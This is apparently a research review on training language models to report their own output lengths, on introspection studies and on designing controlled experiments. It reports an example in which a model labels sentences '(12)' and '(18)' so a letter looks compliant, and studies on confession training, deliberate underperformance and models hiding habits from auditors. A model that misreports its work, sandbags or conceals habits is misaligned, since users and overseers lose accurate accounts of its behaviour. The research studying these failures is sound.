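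On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As the post defines it, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be 22% if the model broke them in 20% of cases, but 5.5% if it broke them in 80%. OpenAI says almost all the failures to confess happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

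In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model's reasoning includes a plan to approximate because exact counts are hard to ensure. The model then writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which makes the letter look compliant. When asked for a confession, it reports that it failed and that the first sentence doesn't appear to have 12 words. The markers are also self-reports, but they repeat the target lengths, as many models' reports did in *LIFEBench*. The model's report was more accurate in the confession, where only honesty mattered.

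There is no evidence that confessions improve the answers. OpenAI describes them as a monitoring tool and says they "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it". The researchers trained a control model without confessions, but OpenAI's post doesn't include the comparison.

LARFT also keeps the report out of the answer's reward. Zhang and Du's team hoped that practice at counting would change how the model writes, whereas OpenAI needs confessions to be honest even if the answers don't improve.

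Separate rewards don't guarantee that the answers stay the same, since training the confession still changes the whole model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that this could in theory harm performance on the main task. It instead trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of added weights. Developers switch the adapter off while the model writes its answer, so the reports can't affect the answers. This would suit a developer who wants an independent check, but it would defeat the purpose of LARFT.

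Training models to make simple reports may carry over to other kinds of reports. *Split Personality Training* describes Self-Report Fine-Tuning, a 2025 method that trained models to admit factual mistakes on easy questions. After this training, the models were more likely to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

### When reports carry over to outputs

In most of these studies, training improved the reports much more than the outputs. RISE and RLCR give the clearest null results, because both include a control without reports and the main accuracy hardly changed in either. They also suggest that adding reports needn't do much harm.

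LARFT's outputs improved substantially over the control, but no published figure shows that its reports did. Only the judging-only experiment of Chen and colleagues suggests sizeable gains in both outputs and reports, mainly for the smallest model. Its reports were probably unusual because making them also gave the model practice at the main task. If that explains the gains, training a model to count should help less.

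But a count may be easier to act on than a judgment of correctness. A model that detects that its proof is wrong still has to find a correct one, and may not be able to, whereas a model with an accurate count can usually end its text closer to the target, as the experiments with external counters showed. The weak results in mathematics therefore don't rule out a larger effect on length control, provided that the model has the count while it is still writing.

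## Whether trained reports show self-knowledge

A model that writes a 150-word summary and then reports "150" correctly describes its own output, but anyone can get the same number by counting the words. Privileged access would require the model to do better than outsiders with the same evidence, and here it can't be more accurate than a word-counting program.

Writing the summary doesn't give the model a private record of it, because reading the same text in the same context produces the same activations. LARFT's counting prompt also doesn't identify the text's author, so practice on it can make a model better at counting without teaching it anything about itself.

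### Reports that the text can't answer

A model can also be asked to forecast a property of its output before there is any text to measure. Suppose a user asks for a summary without naming a length, and the model has to predict how many words it will write. An outsider who sees only the request can't count the words either, so the model could have an advantage. That advantage is hard to demonstrate, though, because the request reveals a lot about the likely length. If a model forecasts its own lengths only as well as the separate estimators in *Length Value Model*, its forecasts don't show an advantage over an outsider.

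Stating a habit is harder still. Suppose someone asks the model, with no article or summary in the prompt, how long its summaries usually are when it is asked for 200 words. The right answer might be "about 150". The model has no record of its past answers, so the habit exists only as a tendency in its weights. It could still answer correctly if its training data described the habit, or if most language models fall short by a similar amount.

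An outsider with access to the model can use the easier method of averaging the lengths of 20 such summaries. If the lengths have a standard deviation of 20 words, the average will typically be within about 5 words of the true mean. Whether the model has privileged access to its habit therefore depends on whether the outsider is allowed to look at samples.

### Rival definitions of introspection

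Much of the current debate goes back to *Looking Inward* by Binder and colleagues (2024). Under its definition, as described in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), a model introspects if it predicts properties of its own answers better than an equally informed outside model can from the same prompt. The outside model has learned from examples of the first model's behaviour.

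A model can meet this definition by self-simulation, that is, by working out the answer it would give and determining the property from it. To report whether its reply to a riddle would begin with a vowel, it can compute the likely first word internally and check the first letter. Length is harder to simulate. A 150-word answer takes roughly 200 passes through the network, each depending on the tokens before it, and the model can't complete them all within one pass. It would need a rougher estimate, such as the one Merzouk and colleagues found in activations at the end of the prompt. A reasoning model could write a draft and count the words, but an outsider can do the same by requesting an answer.

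Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard. According to Singh and colleagues, they require a model's self-report to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of compute or less. A model's count of finished text fails this standard because a few lines of code would be more reliable and use almost no compute.

Singh and colleagues argue that self-knowledge requires second-order computation as well as privileged access. The model must represent something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". They give the counterexample of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow unusually large. The rule could detect tampering reliably, but nothing in it represents the activations as its own. A circuit that converts a running word count into digits would also fall short, because it would just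 turn one internal quantity into an output, as a model does when it classifies the sentiment of a review.

That standard comes from one family of philosophical views, on which a mind inspects its own states through a kind of inner sense or forms higher-order thoughts about them. Other philosophers hold that people know their own minds largely by inference, using the same methods they apply to other people. A model that counts its own summary the same way it would count a journalist's fits the inferential view quite well. Singh and colleagues accept that the inferential standard is easier to meet, but say it isn't what motivates claims that introspective awareness has emerged in language models.

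In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) define introspection by two conditions. A report must be faithful, meaning it matches what the model does, and grounded, meaning it arises from the process it describes. Suppose a model reports its output's length as 150, and that number comes from the same internal count that led it to stop writing. The report is grounded, even though a reader could have produced the same number. If the model stopped for another reason and counted afterwards, the report is just as accurate but not grounded.

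This last definition is the most useful for length control. A developer who wants the model to stop at the right word needs the number it learns to report to have some influence on what it writes, but the model doesn't need to know anything that others can't find out.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses. The models did this better than outside models did, as the researchers' definition requires. The researchers acknowledged that self-simulation could explain this advantage.

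Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, looked for the same advantage across a wider range of questions. They use "self-modeling" for any accurate answer a model gives about its own behaviour, whatever the answer's source. In their main type of question, the model sees a prompt and an edited version and predicts whether the edit would change its answer. The researchers check the prediction by sampling answers to both versions and comparing the most common ones.

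One question asks about the rate at which a feature appears in the model's answers, and the feature can be their length. In a published example about code, Claude Opus 4.7 had to say how likely it was to call certain built-in functions. It answered 0.92, on the grounds that using one of them was the standard approach, but only one of five sampled programs did so. Its score was

1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.48.

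The model had described how programmers usually solve the problem, which wasn't how it solved it.

High scores can be misleading, because a model whose answers rarely change can do well by always predicting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score that a fixed guess based on the overall frequencies would get.

They then used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on questions built from about 100 datasets, and average skill rose in all three. To test whether the models had learned about themselves, they trained Llama and Qwen to predict how often edits would change an answer, and had each predict both models' behaviour. Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. An advantage for self-prediction appeared when they compared Qwen with GPT-OSS-20B, but it wasn't consistent across pairs of models.

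This result is weaker evidence against privileged access than it may seem. Suppose that Qwen is generally ten points better than Llama at predicting models' behaviour, and that every model has a three-point advantage in predicting its own. Qwen would still predict Llama's behaviour seven points better than Llama does. The result does show that any such advantage is small enough for general ability to outweigh it, so an accurate self-report does not prove privileged access.

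The training method also affected how well the skill transferred to other types of question. Reinforcement learning on one type often improved answers to others, although unevenly. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not reliably transfer, and performance fell sharply on unfamiliar types. LARFT's report loss is supervised and always uses the same question, so its models may have learned to answer that question and little else about their own behaviour. The comparison is inexact, though, because those models were also trained on a length reward.

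### Reporting the weights behind a decision

Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested models' reports about something that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature. They describe an experiment in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each shopping for something different, such as condos or refrigerators. Each person had five hidden weights, drawn at random between −100 and 100, that set how much each product feature mattered.

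Atkinson and colleagues, who adapted the experiment, score each product as

score = Σ weight × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

Suppose Gregor Samsa's weights are −100 for a washing machine's noise and +40 for its capacity. A machine at 20% of the noise range and 50% of the capacity range scores −20 + 20 = 0. A machine at 60% of the noise range and 100% of the capacity range scores −60 + 40 = −20, so he prefers the quieter machine. The training data included only such choices and did not state the weights.

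The researchers used a new set of decisions to infer the weights that drove each model's choices. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature. They then fine-tuned the models a second time, on examples of accurate reports, and tested them on kinds of product that this round had left out. The table gives the correlations Singh and colleagues report.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
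|---|---|---|
| Target weights and weights inferred from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported and inferred weights, before report training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reported and inferred weights, after report training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The same for the model's original preferences, before | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same for the model's original preferences, after | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Several simple explanations for the improved reports fail. The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense about what buyers want, and the models' reports before any of this training were almost uncorrelated with the weights (0.10 and −0.01). The models made their choices and reported their weights in separate conversations, so they could not read their earlier choices. Report training also improved reports of preferences that the models had before the experiment, so it taught them more than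 a list of 100 sets of weights.

However, an outsider who collects enough of the model's choices can estimate the weights, which is how the researchers measured them. The model has an advantage only over someone who hasn't sampled its choices. Plunkett and colleagues also raise the possibility that fine-tuning stored facts about the preferences, which the model later looks up, instead of giving it access to a decision as it happens. The same doubt would apply to reports of usual length, because a model could learn "my summaries run to about 150 words" as a fact that has no effect on its summaries.

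### Accurate reports without report training

Atkinson and colleagues asked when such reports become accurate and what changes inside the model when they do. They trained Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the choices, with no examples of reports. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, but accurate reports of the new preferences appeared only at 32 billion parameters. Two saved versions of a 32-billion-parameter model show that these reports also emerged late in training.

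| Training step | Choices match target weights | Reports match choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model could therefore choose well long before it could describe how it chose. When it could reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, although this was tested in only one run. Early in training, the model may already have had the information but needed intermediate steps to put it into words. This resembles the counting failures reported by Ait Hou and colleagues, in which activations held the right count but the answer was wrong.

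Evidence from inside the network suggests that a model's ability to report its preferences depends on where they are stored. The researchers removed the trained changes one layer at a time and found that the later version depended on layers five or six positions earlier in the network. They suggest that preferences have to be stored early enough for the model's existing machinery for describing things to reach them. To test this, they trained a 14B model but allowed changes only in the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. It then reported its preferences much more accurately than when every layer could change.

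The researchers next tried to identify which models reported faithfully without reading the reports. They trained a small adapter on each of the two saved versions for one new character, producing 32 matched pairs. All of these models chose well, but only those built on the later version reported accurately. The researchers then scored how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured the similarity between the two sets of scores. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

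The contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38 in both groups. The contributions to choosing also peaked at layer 38 in the faithful models, but at layer 49 in the others. The researchers also switched on only the adapter parts that mattered most for one task and tested the models on the other task. To recover a given share of the adapter's effect, the faithful models needed only a twelfth to an eighth as many parts as the others. These interventions are direct evidence that choosing and reporting use more of the same parts in the faithful models.

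It is less clear whether the sharing comes from faithfulness. Every faithful model started from the later version and every unfaithful one from the earlier version, so the experiment can't separate accurate reporting from other effects of 2,000 more training steps. The two groups' scores also overlap, so a single model's score is a poor guide to whether it is faithful. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports for unrelated reasons.

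A report loss for length trains reports in order to improve length control, whereas in this experiment practice at a behaviour eventually produced accurate reports of it. LARFT's length reward alone might therefore improve a model's word counts, and the published results are not enough to determine whether it does. If it does, better counts after joint training would not show that the report loss had produced them.

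### When behaviour changes but the labels don't

Training a model to report its behaviour can change that behaviour. If a developer teaches a model that its summaries usually have 150 words while a length reward moves them towards 200, the 150-word label is soon out of date. A word count for a particular text stays correct because the text doesn't change.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what a model learns from such ageing labels. In one of their tasks, Qwen3-8B answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint. The model must then say whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. If it answers A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation is that the answer would change to B. The researchers took all the labels from the model before training and used the loss

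total loss = explanation loss + λ × drift in behaviour.

The second term penalises the model for answering questions differently from its original version. Here λ multiplies this penalty, whereas in LARFT it multiplies the report loss.

Some answers changed anyway, and in those cases the old label no longer described the model. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a second task, which tested whether the model judged people more kindly when they told their own story, and 63% in a third, which tested whether a user's stated role affected refusals. A model that had only memorised its labels would have described the old behaviour. General knowledge about language models couldn't easily explain the matches either, because it applies equally well to the old and new versions.

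The effect depended on the penalty that limited drift. Without it, behaviour changed more, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. With it, the explanations even matched behaviour that other training had introduced. The researchers taught one model to answer nonsense questions without showing it any explanations for them. Its explanations of its answers were correct 90.5% of the time on the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% on new ones. A model that had learned to explain but had never seen the nonsense questions predicted this model's behaviour no better than chance.

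Guo and colleagues looked for a common cause by copying activations from one prompt into another and measuring how far each change moved the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This fits self-simulation, because the explanation prompt contains the original question and the model could reuse the computation that answers it. Self-simulation gives the model an advantage over outsiders but doesn't require second-order computation, and Guo and colleagues don't claim to show metacognition.

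They propose that explanations follow behaviour only if the labels stay close enough to what the model currently does. When they replaced a share of the labels with random wrong answers at every step, the effect appeared with at least 70% correct labels and vanished at 60%. But another of their experiments doesn't fit this threshold well. They trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which matched Qwen's original explanations in only 53% of cases. Qwen's explanations still described its own current behaviour best, though their accuracy fell to 69%, from 88% with Qwen's own labels. Systematic errors may do less harm than random ones, or the proposed rule may need revising. A test of different learning rates also gave evidence against the rule.

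Zeng and colleagues reported a compatible result, finding no significant difference between using labels from the untrained model and using labels recomputed during training. However, they kept the weight changes small. A length reward can change a model's habits a great deal, as it did in LARFT, so labels made before training could be badly wrong by the end.

### Knowledge of oneself or of AI models in general

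A model might describe its habits correctly by drawing on general information about how language models behave. For instance, the report "I usually fall short on 8,000-word requests" has a good chance of being right, since most models in *LIFEBench* fell short on them.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for self-knowledge by asking models the same questions about themselves and about AI agents in general. Their study covers nine evaluations and 12 model configurations from six companies. In one evaluation, a model answers questions correctly, a user then disagrees, and the researchers measure how often the model gives in for each school or university subject. They ask the model to predict these rates for itself and then for "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

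| Information in the prompt | Question about the model itself | Question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

When models could see the test questions, asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI in general. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was a better guide to a model's behaviour than its own answer, scoring 0.35. A model's predictions also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, at 0.25 against 0.27.

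Seeing a record of its own behaviour didn't help a model more than it helped an outsider. When the prompt included the model's measured behaviour in other situations, its predictions reached 0.19, while those of Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same record as an outside analyst, reached 0.28. Larger models weren't clearly better at describing themselves, though the data can't rule out a small improvement.

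The one clear effect of naming the model was to make its answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, its predictions about itself averaged 0.15 lower than its predictions about AI in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. The word counts that models reported in *LIFEBench* were similarly biased towards the target length.

A model can show self-knowledge only where its habits differ from those of other models, so the strength of this evidence depends on how much models differ. In one evaluation, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model, so there was almost nothing distinctive for a model to know about itself. In the evaluations of whether AI agents follow company policies, the share was 97%. Habits in output length would need the same check.

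Following Binder and colleagues, Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to make the kind of prediction they were trained on, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their reports partly described their behaviour before training. Training them to state rates across many prompts didn't improve their predictions from the exact test questions, and training on single prompts didn't improve their predictions of general tendencies.

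This seems to contradict *Introspective Coupling*, where reports did keep up with behaviour, but the difference may lie in what the models reported. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that fine-tuning can connect a report to the model's response to a single prompt because that response is present in the computation that produces it. A rate across many prompts isn't present in any single computation, so fine-tuning can only store it as a fact. Guo and colleagues asked only about single prompts, and even then they needed a penalty on drift. The explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it by changing only the type of report.

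On this account, the length of one answer falls between the two. It concerns a single prompt, but the model needs hundreds of passes to produce the answer, and only part of the information about its length is present at the start. The usual length of a model's answers is clearly a rate across prompts, and a model trained to state it would probably learn a number that goes out of date.

### Reports that differ only with the weights

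Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, came closest to having models state their habits without examples in the prompt. They fine-tuned hundreds of versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known habit, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter to make each version describe its own habit when asked a general question about its behaviour.

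The question and the adapter were the same for every version, so the differences between accurate descriptions had to come from each version's weights, not from the prompt or general knowledge about AI. The adapter also worked on new models. An automated investigator used it on 56 models trained to hide a worrying habit and identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. In a test of Qwen3 models, the adapter's success rate on new examples of familiar kinds of habit rose with model size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion.

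But the descriptions are often wrong. For two models that were deliberately underperforming, the adapter reported this in 33% of its answers. It reported the same thing in 16% of its answers about models with other hidden habits. It was also worse at reporting habits that the model already had when the adapter was trained on it. For two such habits, it succeeded 8 to 10% of the time, compared with 22 to 26% when the researchers added the same habits later.

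That is a drawback for reports of usual length, which is normally a habit of the original model. A tendency to write 150 words instead of 200 is also much less distinctive than sabotaging spelling corrections. It is debatable whether the result counts as self-knowledge, because the adapter may be giving the model access to its own habits, or it may be an outside instrument that reads them from the weights. Developers who only want to know what a model does can use the adapter in either case.

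### The sceptical case

Singh and colleagues re-examined claims of introspection in models with no special training for it. In one type of experiment, researchers compute a label from the model's activations as it reads a sentence, show the model several labelled sentences, and ask it to label new ones. Success may not show that the model can observe its activations, because a simple classifier that saw only the words' initial representations, before the network had processed them in context, did as well as the model. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell to about what it would get by always giving the most common label.

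Word count is a clear case of what they object to, because the text gives away the same number that the activations may contain.

In another type of experiment, researchers alter the model's activations directly, which can't be seen in the text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025) added a pattern representing a concept to a Claude model's activations, and the model sometimes correctly reported interference. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open models and added a case that left the activations alone but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified this as tampering too. Even when given a separate answer option for prompt manipulation, they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. They seemed to detect that something was odd without identifying its source.

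Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, add that even correct reports of tampering may require very little self-knowledge. They altered the activations of one sentence in a list of nine and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was. The model was right 89.6% of the time under the most favourable settings, but a linear probe was right 99.1% of the time. The probe also found the sentence 37.2% of the time in an untrained network, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The tampering evidently left a trace that was easy to find, so a model could report it without any wider ability to inspect its own computation.

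Early in training, the same probe was already 98.3% accurate while the model's answers were at chance, so, as with encoded length, the information was present long before the model could report it. Rubin and colleagues also cite work by Tang and colleagues (2026) in which accurate reports of an internal signal relied on something merely correlated with it. Training on direct changes to the signal reduced this reliance.

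These criticisms apply less directly to trained reports. Singh and colleagues chose to test models without such training because fine-tuning might install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. They grant that Plunkett's design largely rules out guessing from the prompt, and that researchers could probably train models to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. But they argue that such success still wouldn't establish second-order computation.

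Evidence from inside the models is the best available reply. Singh and colleagues themselves ask for more than accurate answers, and *Introspective Coupling* and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* both show that reports can share machinery with the behaviour they describe. This supports the claim that the reports are grounded, but it doesn't show that a model represents its behaviour as its own, since a shared circuit could contribute to both an answer and a report without that representation.

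The dispute is partly about what counts as self-knowledge. A developer may need only a trained mechanism that reports one property correctly. But a safety auditor who wants to ask a model about its undisclosed aims needs to know whether the ability extends beyond the reports it was trained to make, and the narrow transfer in most of these experiments is a reason for caution.

### What a word-count report could pass

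The table applies the main tests to the three kinds of report about length. "Possible" means a report could pass in principle, since none of these studies ran the tests on word counts.

| Test | Count of finished text | Forecast of one answer | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats another model with the same evidence | No, because the text gives the answer | Possible | Possible if the other model has no samples |
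| Beats any equally cheap method | No, because a program counts exactly | Difficult | Difficult, because averaging samples works well |
| Beats the same question about AI in general | No, because authorship doesn't affect the count | Possible | Possible if the model's habits are unusual |
| Follows new behaviour despite old labels | Doesn't apply, because a count never goes out of date | Possible | Doubtful |
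| Shares a cause with the behaviour | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Involves second-order computation | Accuracy can't show it | Accuracy can't show it | Accuracy can't show it |

LARFT's task, counting finished text, can pass only the test of a shared cause. It would pass if the count behind the report also helped the model decide when to stop. Singh and colleagues would accept a model's use of a self-representation for control as one form of stronger, though not conclusive, evidence that the representation is real. Using the count to decide when to stop is what matters most for length control, and it would also make the claim of self-knowledge more credible, even though the report contains no information that a reader lacks.

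None of the experiments on trained reports gave the model a requirement, such as a word limit, and then compared how well it complied with and without the report training. Guo and colleagues measured behaviour but were trying to keep it the same, and they found that training on explanations alone changed it substantially. Blandfort and Pawar also saw behaviour change after fine-tuning on self-predictions, but they too had no target for judging whether the change was an improvement.

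Zeng and colleagues tried using self-reports to help people improve prompts, which is another way to control a model's outputs. The reports contained some useful suggestions, but the effects were small and depended on the setting. A person or program would also have to act on the reports, whereas a report loss is supposed to change the writing directly.

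## Designing a test that separates the possible explanations

When a report loss improves adherence, the model may have become better at counting words in general, or it may have learned to track the length of its own text. The improvement may also be unrelated to counting, because any extra loss can act as regularisation, which stops the model from fitting the quirks of the main objective too closely. An extra loss can also increase exploration by keeping the model's answers varied. To tell these explanations apart, developers can train several versions of the same model, changing one part of the training at a time.

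### Six versions of the training

All six versions, or arms, start from the same model and use the same length reward, prompts and number of updates.

| Arm | Added to the length reward | Example for a 150-word summary |
|---|---|---|
| Length reward only | Nothing | None |
| Own text | Word-count reports on the model's current answers | The summary, labelled "150" |
| Other text | Reports on another model's answers of the same lengths | A different 150-word summary, labelled "150" |
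| Shuffled labels | Reports on the model's own answers, with the counts swapped at random | The summary, labelled "430" |
| Unrelated task | A question about the same text that doesn't concern length | The summary, labelled with a topic code such as "217" |
| Entropy bonus | A stronger incentive to vary word choices | None |

LARFT's published ablations vary the weight and timing of the reports but include none of the last four arms.

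For the other-text arm, developers can record the lengths of the model's current answers at each step and draw texts of the same lengths from a stored pool. Otherwise the other-text and own-text arms would also differ in how much practice the model gets at each length.

With shuffled labels, the model can learn the format of a report and the usual range of numbers, but not how to count. Developers should swap labels between different requests, because four answers to one request often have similar lengths, and swapping labels among them would leave many roughly right. The model can never learn to predict random labels, so their gradients stay large and may do harm. If the model trained on shuffled labels does worse than one trained with the length reward alone, then beating it is only weak evidence that learning to count helped.

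Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used random rewards as a similar control when they trained a model to reason in Greek. Reinforcement learning with the actual reward cut the share of answers missing the requested final line from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards left it flat. The improvement therefore came from what the reward measured, not from the additional training.

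The unrelated task should also have a number as its answer and take some time to learn, or its loss will soon fall to near zero. Developers could assign arbitrary three-digit codes to 300 topics and train the model to report the code for each text's topic. They can then adjust the weight on this task's loss until its gradients are about as large as those from counting. Because the task adds as much text as the word-count reports, it also controls for the additional computation.

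Zhang and colleagues use the same entropy coefficient with and without reports, so the entropy arm needs a higher one. Developers can try several values in short runs and keep the one that brings the model's entropy closest to the own-text arm's throughout training.

### What each explanation predicts

In this table, "full gain" means the same improvement over the length reward alone as in the own-text arm.

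| Explanation | Other text | Shuffled labels | Unrelated task | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General counting skill | Full gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Tracking of its own text | Smaller gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Regularisation | Full gain | Full gain, unless the noise does harm | Full gain | Perhaps some gain |
| More exploration | Gain only if entropy stays high | Gain only if entropy stays high | Gain only if entropy stays high | Full gain |

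If training on other text produced the full gain, that would show that the model doesn't need to practise on its own writing. The model might still use a running count, since it could learn to keep one from other people's summaries and use it in its own. To find out whether a count guides the writing, developers have to change the count, as Gurnee and colleagues did for line breaks. They could make the activations at word 120 resemble those at word 180 and see whether the summary ends early.

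If training a model to count its own text improves length control more than training it on other text, the model might just have become better at counting phrases it often uses. Developers can check this by having the model trained on other text count the answers of the model trained on its own text. If it counts them just as accurately but still keeps to length targets less well, counting accuracy on that style of text can't explain the difference. Comparing the two kinds of training varies whose text the model practises on, whereas the cross-model comparison in introspection research varies which model makes the prediction.

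The results may also fit a mixture of explanations. Suppose that reports on the model's own text add nine points, reports on other text add six, the entropy bonus adds three, and the remaining arms add nothing. Reports on other text would then provide most of the gain, and some of it might come from exploration. To check whether these gains overlap, developers could add the larger entropy bonus to both the own-text arm and the arm with only the length reward, and see whether the reports still add nine points.

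### What to measure

After training, each model should write answers to a set of test prompts, then count the words in each answer without seeing the request. This gives two errors for each answer, the actual length minus the target and the reported length minus the actual length.

The correlation between these errors can show whether writing and reporting depend on the same count. Suppose the model has an internal count that runs slow. When asked for 200 words, it stops when its count reaches 200 and overshoots by 20 words. When it counts the finished text, the same slow count leads it to report 200 words instead of 220. Over many texts, a shared count would make the two errors strongly negatively correlated, even though the counting prompt never shows the target. If stopping and reporting were unrelated, the correlation would be close to zero.

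Developers should calculate the correlation separately for each target length, since both errors grow with length. They should also have a different model count the same texts. If its errors follow the same pattern, the cause may be something in the texts, such as hyphenated words that any model would miscount, or a tendency to guess a typical length.

A weak correlation can also result from noisy or nearly constant data. In their study of self-prediction, Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in each measurement, and dropped cases in which behaviour hardly varied. A model that always lands within three words of its target would be such a case.

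Tests on unfamiliar requests show how general the improvement is. Developers could leave out targets of 300 to 400 words and everything above 1,000 words during training, then test both ranges. A running count that works at 250 words should also work at 350. Developers could also ask for a number of sentences or characters. Each test should measure the difference between arms, because the effect of the length reward may also carry over to new lengths.

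A judge that doesn't know which arm produced a text should rate its quality. The models should then be tested on mathematics and other general abilities. Blandfort and Pawar's procedure is a good example to follow for all these measures. They chose their settings on one set of data, stated their claims in advance, and then ran the evaluation once on the remaining data.

### How many prompts and training seeds

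A training seed sets the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the prompts. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models, so some of the difference between two arms is due to chance. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much that chance variation affects a test for a 3-point difference in length score.

- The average score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points.
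- The true difference between the arms varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 10 points.
- A single answer's score varies around the model's average for that prompt with a standard deviation of 20 points.

The usual aim is to detect a real difference 80% of the time while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two finished models that answer each prompt once, the formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives

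prompts = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10² + 20² + 20²) / 3² = 784.

About 800 prompts are therefore enough to establish which of these two models is better. They aren't enough to establish which training method is better, because another seed could have produced a different winner. With S seeds per arm and P prompts, the variance of the measured difference between the methods is approximately

2 × 2² / S + 10² / P + 2 × 20² / (S × P).

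The standard error is the square root of this, and the smallest difference that the test can detect 80% of the time is 2.8 times the standard error.

| Seeds per arm | Prompts | Standard error | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 800 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 800 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

Using ten times as many prompts barely helps, but training with nine seeds makes the 3-point difference detectable. Wang (2025) explains why in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. The randomness in sampling answers is independent across questions, so it averages out over many of them, but a training seed affects all the answers together. If an unlucky run produces a model that stops 5% too early, it will tend to do so on every prompt, so adding prompts won't average out the error.

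The required number of seeds depends heavily on the assumed spread of 2 points, and published figures vary widely. *PRIOR* (2026) describes GRPO training of a 7B model from two starting points, with three seeds each and standard deviations in accuracy of 0.19 and 1.08 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a much larger model three times and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4. The gap between the best and worst runs was larger than every effect of data or training recipe that they had been trying to interpret. With 800 prompts and the other assumptions unchanged, the example would need two seeds per arm at a spread of 0.2 points, four at 1.1 and 39 at 4.4.

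These spreads are all for accuracy, so length scores may behave differently. In the three Greek runs, the median reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. A 15% difference would matter a lot to a test of length control, though Kirouane and Petrocheilos consider these lengths stable.

Developers should therefore first measure how much scores vary between runs in their own setting. Three runs give only a rough estimate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 for the standard deviation of 4.4. Publishing every run's score also helps, because one failed run among several good ones calls for a different response than scores that are evenly spread.

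A single run can still support some claims. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, accepts one seed when measurements within the run can bound the variation, as with generation speed. It rejects a 2-point gain in accuracy from one seed, because most of the variation is between seeds. By the same logic, developers can measure how well one finished model counts without retraining it, but they can't conclude from that one run that the report loss caused its adherence.

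### Analysing the results

Both models in a comparison should answer the same prompts, and the analysis should use the difference between their scores on each prompt. Miller recommends this because some prompts are hard for every model, and subtracting the scores removes that shared difficulty. He also advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under test. Sampling more answers per prompt is safer, but it would help little in the example, where the nine models in each arm already give nine answers to each prompt.

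Prompts that share a task are not independent. *LIFEBench* combines each task with ten lengths, so 800 prompts with exact length targets would come from only 80 tasks. Miller recommends calculating standard errors that treat each group of related questions as a cluster. On one reading test, the clustered standard error was three times the unclustered one. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

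Developers also need to decide whether their conclusion is about the test prompts or about requests in general. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In the example, the formula should include the term 10² / P only if the developers want to generalize beyond their 800 prompts.

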